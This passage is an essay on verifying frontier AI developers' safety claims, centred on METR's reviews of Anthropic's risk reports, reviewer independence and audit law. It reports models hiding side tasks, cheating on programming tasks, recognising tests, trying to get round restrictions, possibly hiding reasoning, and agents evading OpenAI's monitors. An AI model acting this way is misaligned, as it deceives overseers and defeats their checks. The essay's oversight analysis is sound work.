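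These critics worried more about later models than about Opus 4.6. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect it to be dangerous, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right about the level of protection it needed. But Mowshowitz no longer trusted the procedures to reveal that a future model should be held back. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. Mowshowitz argued that as models get better at this, seeing no deception becomes weaker evidence that there is none.

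The complaint about supervision is partly fair, because models do most of the reading, but people are also involved. Before Anthropic decided on safeguards for Opus 4.6, a separate internal team criticised the report on the model's capabilities. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand and spent over a hundred hours on the alignment assessment. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mowshowitz also warned against judging Anthropic more harshly than companies that disclose less.

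People could not do all this reading. If the training review for Opus 4.8 covered 300,000 records and each took five minutes, one person would need 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Reading a small sample isn't enough either, because some serious behaviours are very rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts by Mythos Preview to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 random responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one case.

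So automated screening is necessary, but it can use more than one model family, and people can spend their limited time checking the screen. They can find false alarms by reading the records it flags, as in the institute's study, but missed cases are harder to find. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen records that the screen had passed and found no misconduct, up to about 0.3% of the passed records could still contain some, at 95% confidence, or 900 out of 300,000.

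A team can check the screen more efficiently by planting known cases, much as mutation testing plants faults in a program. It could hide 100 records of sabotage among the real ones and count how many the screen catches. It could then give the same records to another developer's model and see whether that model misses the same cases. People or an unrelated model should write at least some of the planted cases, since a Claude model might leave out the kinds of misconduct that Claude graders overlook.

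## What do outside reviewers add, and how independent are they?

A developer can also ask outsiders to examine its evidence. METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR repeatedly agreed that the risk was low, but it found mistakes and gaps in Anthropic's argument.

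### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic's summer 2025 report covered *sabotage risk* from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the risk that a misaligned model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the full text, a critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive reasoning during training.

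That assumption matters because these models write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on being able to spot bad intentions in that reasoning. A model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem.

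METR only had to ask what an answer was based on, which didn't require knowing more about the training than Anthropic's staff did. The review also depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty, because the company did the investigating. A review like this is better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception. To test the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, so that the answers could not influence what the employees said. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, who didn't substantially contradict the company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into each model.

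METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was unsure about one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. The model might have recognised the tests as artificial. It also cheated in more than 10% of runs on METR's own set of long programming tasks, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5, although METR calls the comparison "not rigorous".

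The review also gives more detail about the staff survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Following up only on unwelcome answers can bias a survey in much the same way that investigating only failed tests can bias a score.

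Anthropic privately told METR about flaws in the method of one of its experiments, which measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had flaws nobody had caught.

Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. But the review came too late to influence the decision to release Opus 4.6. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who had to decide before release would not have had that evidence.

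### Two reviews of automated research

METR's next review, in May 2026, was its most critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, because it had few respondents and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

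METR writes that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release, including from its own evaluations. This makes METR's agreement more informative, because it shows that a weak argument could lead METR to disagree.

METR published its original review alongside its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounts for changes Anthropic planned to make. Readers can therefore see which problems Anthropic fixed only after an outside reviewer pointed them out.

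By November, the question was how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August report had said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The public wording was consistent with that figure but would also have been consistent with one as low as 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

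METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the filing doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind.

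A longer assessment appeared on the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its main estimates:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Range that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
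| The same score under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The last row helps reconcile METR's estimate with Anthropic's public statement. If the rate of improvement had doubled, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not yet doubled the company's speed, even if its models were improving twice as fast as before. However, METR's figure is for October, Anthropic's statement is from August, and both are very uncertain.

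In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts, on the assumption that it isn't silently leaving out the worst. Unlike an ordinary reader, a reviewer who sees the private version can check that assumption.

### Who can open the door, and who can edit the text?

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes METR as "an independent monitoring group". Whether METR is independent depends on the same separations that apply to any other verifier, starting with control. Anthropic decides what METR may see, and until recently could also stop it from publishing.

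| METR's publication | What METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | Full report, internal data, written answers, one interview | Review before publication | Made no changes |
| March 2026, sabotage risk | Full report, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto and redaction | Had one passage reworded |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Veto and redaction | Made no redactions |
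| November 2026, speed of research | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

The third row covers *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). METR began it before the terms improved, and its only source was Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

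Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews, but reviewers who know that a company can suppress their work may soften their criticism in advance. METR reports no such pressure, and the May review was critical. Still, an outsider can't tell from a review whether the reviewers held back criticism.

The terms changed in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto the published conclusions.

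Even without the veto, METR could not decide which evidence to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk and reveal where redactions mattered. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

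Anthropic redacted the most text from the assessment for which it had shared the most information. This makes sense, because reviewers with deeper access rely more on facts that a company wants to keep secret. Deeper access can therefore make METR better informed without making its conclusions easier for others to check. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

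As a partial remedy, a second organisation with no ties to METR could see the redacted evidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. The public would then no longer depend on one group's reading of the evidence, and competitors would learn nothing more.

METR (2026) also summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic's system card, but not under the October terms. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. Readers who see METR's name on both documents could easily assume it had the same freedom in each.

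In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four assessors reduces dependence on any one of them. The agreed scope could be a more serious limit than redaction, because readers can see that something was redacted but may never hear about a subject outside the scope.

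### Payment and other ties

METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for these reviews, but it does accept free use of AI models. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (the units in which developers sell use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges answers no. Gyges estimates that METR's tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to Gyges, METR recently received ten million dollars from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges argues that such links would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company.

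The tokens and social ties are legitimate concerns. The funding link is weaker evidence, because the money passed through two other organisations and Gyges admits to having no proof that the donors intended it for METR. None of these ties shows that METR has changed a finding. METR's May review and its November account of the 1.97 figure both embarrassed Anthropic, which is some evidence against capture. But METR risks less by criticising an argument than by concluding that a model is too dangerous to release, and none of its reviews has yet concluded that.

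Studies of other industries suggest that it matters who pays the reviewer. Credit-rating agencies used to charge investors, who want accurate ratings, but later switched to charging bond issuers, which want high ones. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing suggests that who paid affected the ratings, though the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate.

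A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence because it could compare reports with the truth. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed some of 473 plants under different rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
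2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

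The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each mattered. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much as how the auditors were paid, because an auditor who can be caught has a reason to be careful. They would also be the hardest part to copy for AI, since nobody can directly measure whether a model's risk is "very low" the way a technician can measure a chimney again. Developers could still adopt the first two rules by paying into a common fund that assigns a reviewer to each company. METR might then depend less on any one developer's goodwill.

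### Where the reviewers start

Most of METR's reviews began with Anthropic's own report. Like a verifier that reads the producer's code before writing tests, METR may therefore accept the company's choice of questions along with its answers. But METR noticed that the February report had omitted partial automation, so it doesn't always stay within the company's framework. METR's 2025 checklist also helped keep its review independent, because METR had used a similar one for GPT-5 and so had not built it entirely around Anthropic's argument.

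A reviewer can go further by making its own assessment first. METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot studied whether AI agents inside these companies might intentionally cause harm, considering their abilities, possible motives and opportunities. METR tested internal models and read their reasoning. The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR asked all four companies the same questions, which makes it harder for any one to leave out an awkward subject.

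Reviewers also rely on developers' models for some of their work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis in the November assessment, so Claude probably helped to analyse the evidence about Claude. This is less serious than letting Claude decide the conclusion, since people can rerun a calculation with another tool. It would matter more if Claude had chosen which of thousands of internal messages METR's staff should read. The advice METR gave Anthropic in March also applies to METR's own reviews. It recommended using several different language models for important reviews, with people checking the results, in case a single model missed something or colluded.

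METR's reviews differ most in whether they use methods separate from Anthropic's. When METR runs its own programming tasks, as it did with Opus 4.6, it produces evidence that Anthropic did not write. For the November assessment, it worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa reports that it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR could therefore have checked whether Anthropic's benchmark scores were consistent with other records, but not whether the models could do the tasks.

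### What companies have to do by law

All of these reviews were voluntary. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and can require an outside review. METR's accounts of its October 2025 and March 2026 reviews begin with Anthropic sharing a draft and mention no request from the Trust, so the Trust does not appear to have required either one.

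American states have started to impose legal duties, mostly for disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A company can satisfy these duties by describing its own checks, without letting anyone else repeat them.

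*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and, unlike METR's current access, won't depend on a company's goodwill. But a legal duty to have an auditor doesn't make the auditor independent. The Gujarat plants were also legally required to have auditors, who still misreported.

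The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Under Article 92, the European Commission can also evaluate such a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or if it suspects a serious risk. The Commission can choose and pay these experts, so the developer neither controls nor pays them. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to independent external evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available. The EU has no general annual audit like the one in Illinois.

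### Cost, delay and inside knowledge

Independent review costs money and takes up the time of a company's staff. METR's November assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That is very little for a company the size of Anthropic. Qualified people with no ties to the industry are scarcer than money or staff time. Gyges puts METR's entire staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and argues that so few people could not even record what the company does, let alone check it.

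A reviewer can rely on a sample instead of checking everything, but only if the reviewer chooses the sample. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, so METR could not be sure of seeing the records it would have picked. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The objection is sound, even with the publication rights METR gained in October.

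Delay may be a greater problem than cost. METR spent about ten weeks on its first review and published it in October 2025, five months after Opus 4 came out. Its November 2026 review covered models Anthropic already had in mid-July. By the time a careful review is published, a company may be using a more capable model to build the next one. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, before the model's release, which shows that outsiders can work faster, but with much less access to internal information. Reviewers based permanently inside a company could be both fast and thorough, because they wouldn't have to learn its systems anew for each report. But they might also come to share its assumptions, as the developer's colleagues do in IEEE 1012's "internal" form of verification.

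Outsiders also know less than insiders, and some of METR's objections to Anthropic's work came from missing information rather than faults in the work. In March 2026, METR withdrew or softened several criticisms after Anthropic gave it private explanations. For example, METR first thought it had too little information about whether Anthropic's training tasks might reward power-seeking. It downgraded this objection after Anthropic shared more about its automated scan of the tasks. The scan had failed on 4% of them, but learning that people had done a basic check of those substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

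Insiders can overlook problems that are obvious to a newcomer. NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle is often given as an example, although it doesn't show how many of the problems NASA's own engineers would have found in time. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a more specific case. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it and learned that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers knew much less about the system than the people who built it, but their only job was to find out where it failed.

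Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant compares a company's books with established rules, but AI companies rarely make standard claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

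This is a strong reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as a certificate of safety, but a weaker reason to postpone audits, because some claims are already easy to check. An auditor in Illinois could establish whether a company ran the tests it had promised, counted the results correctly and reported the incidents it knew about. METR found the miscounted survey answer without any theory of how models might escape control. Such an audit would verify that a company had followed its safety framework, but not that following it is enough to prevent a catastrophe.
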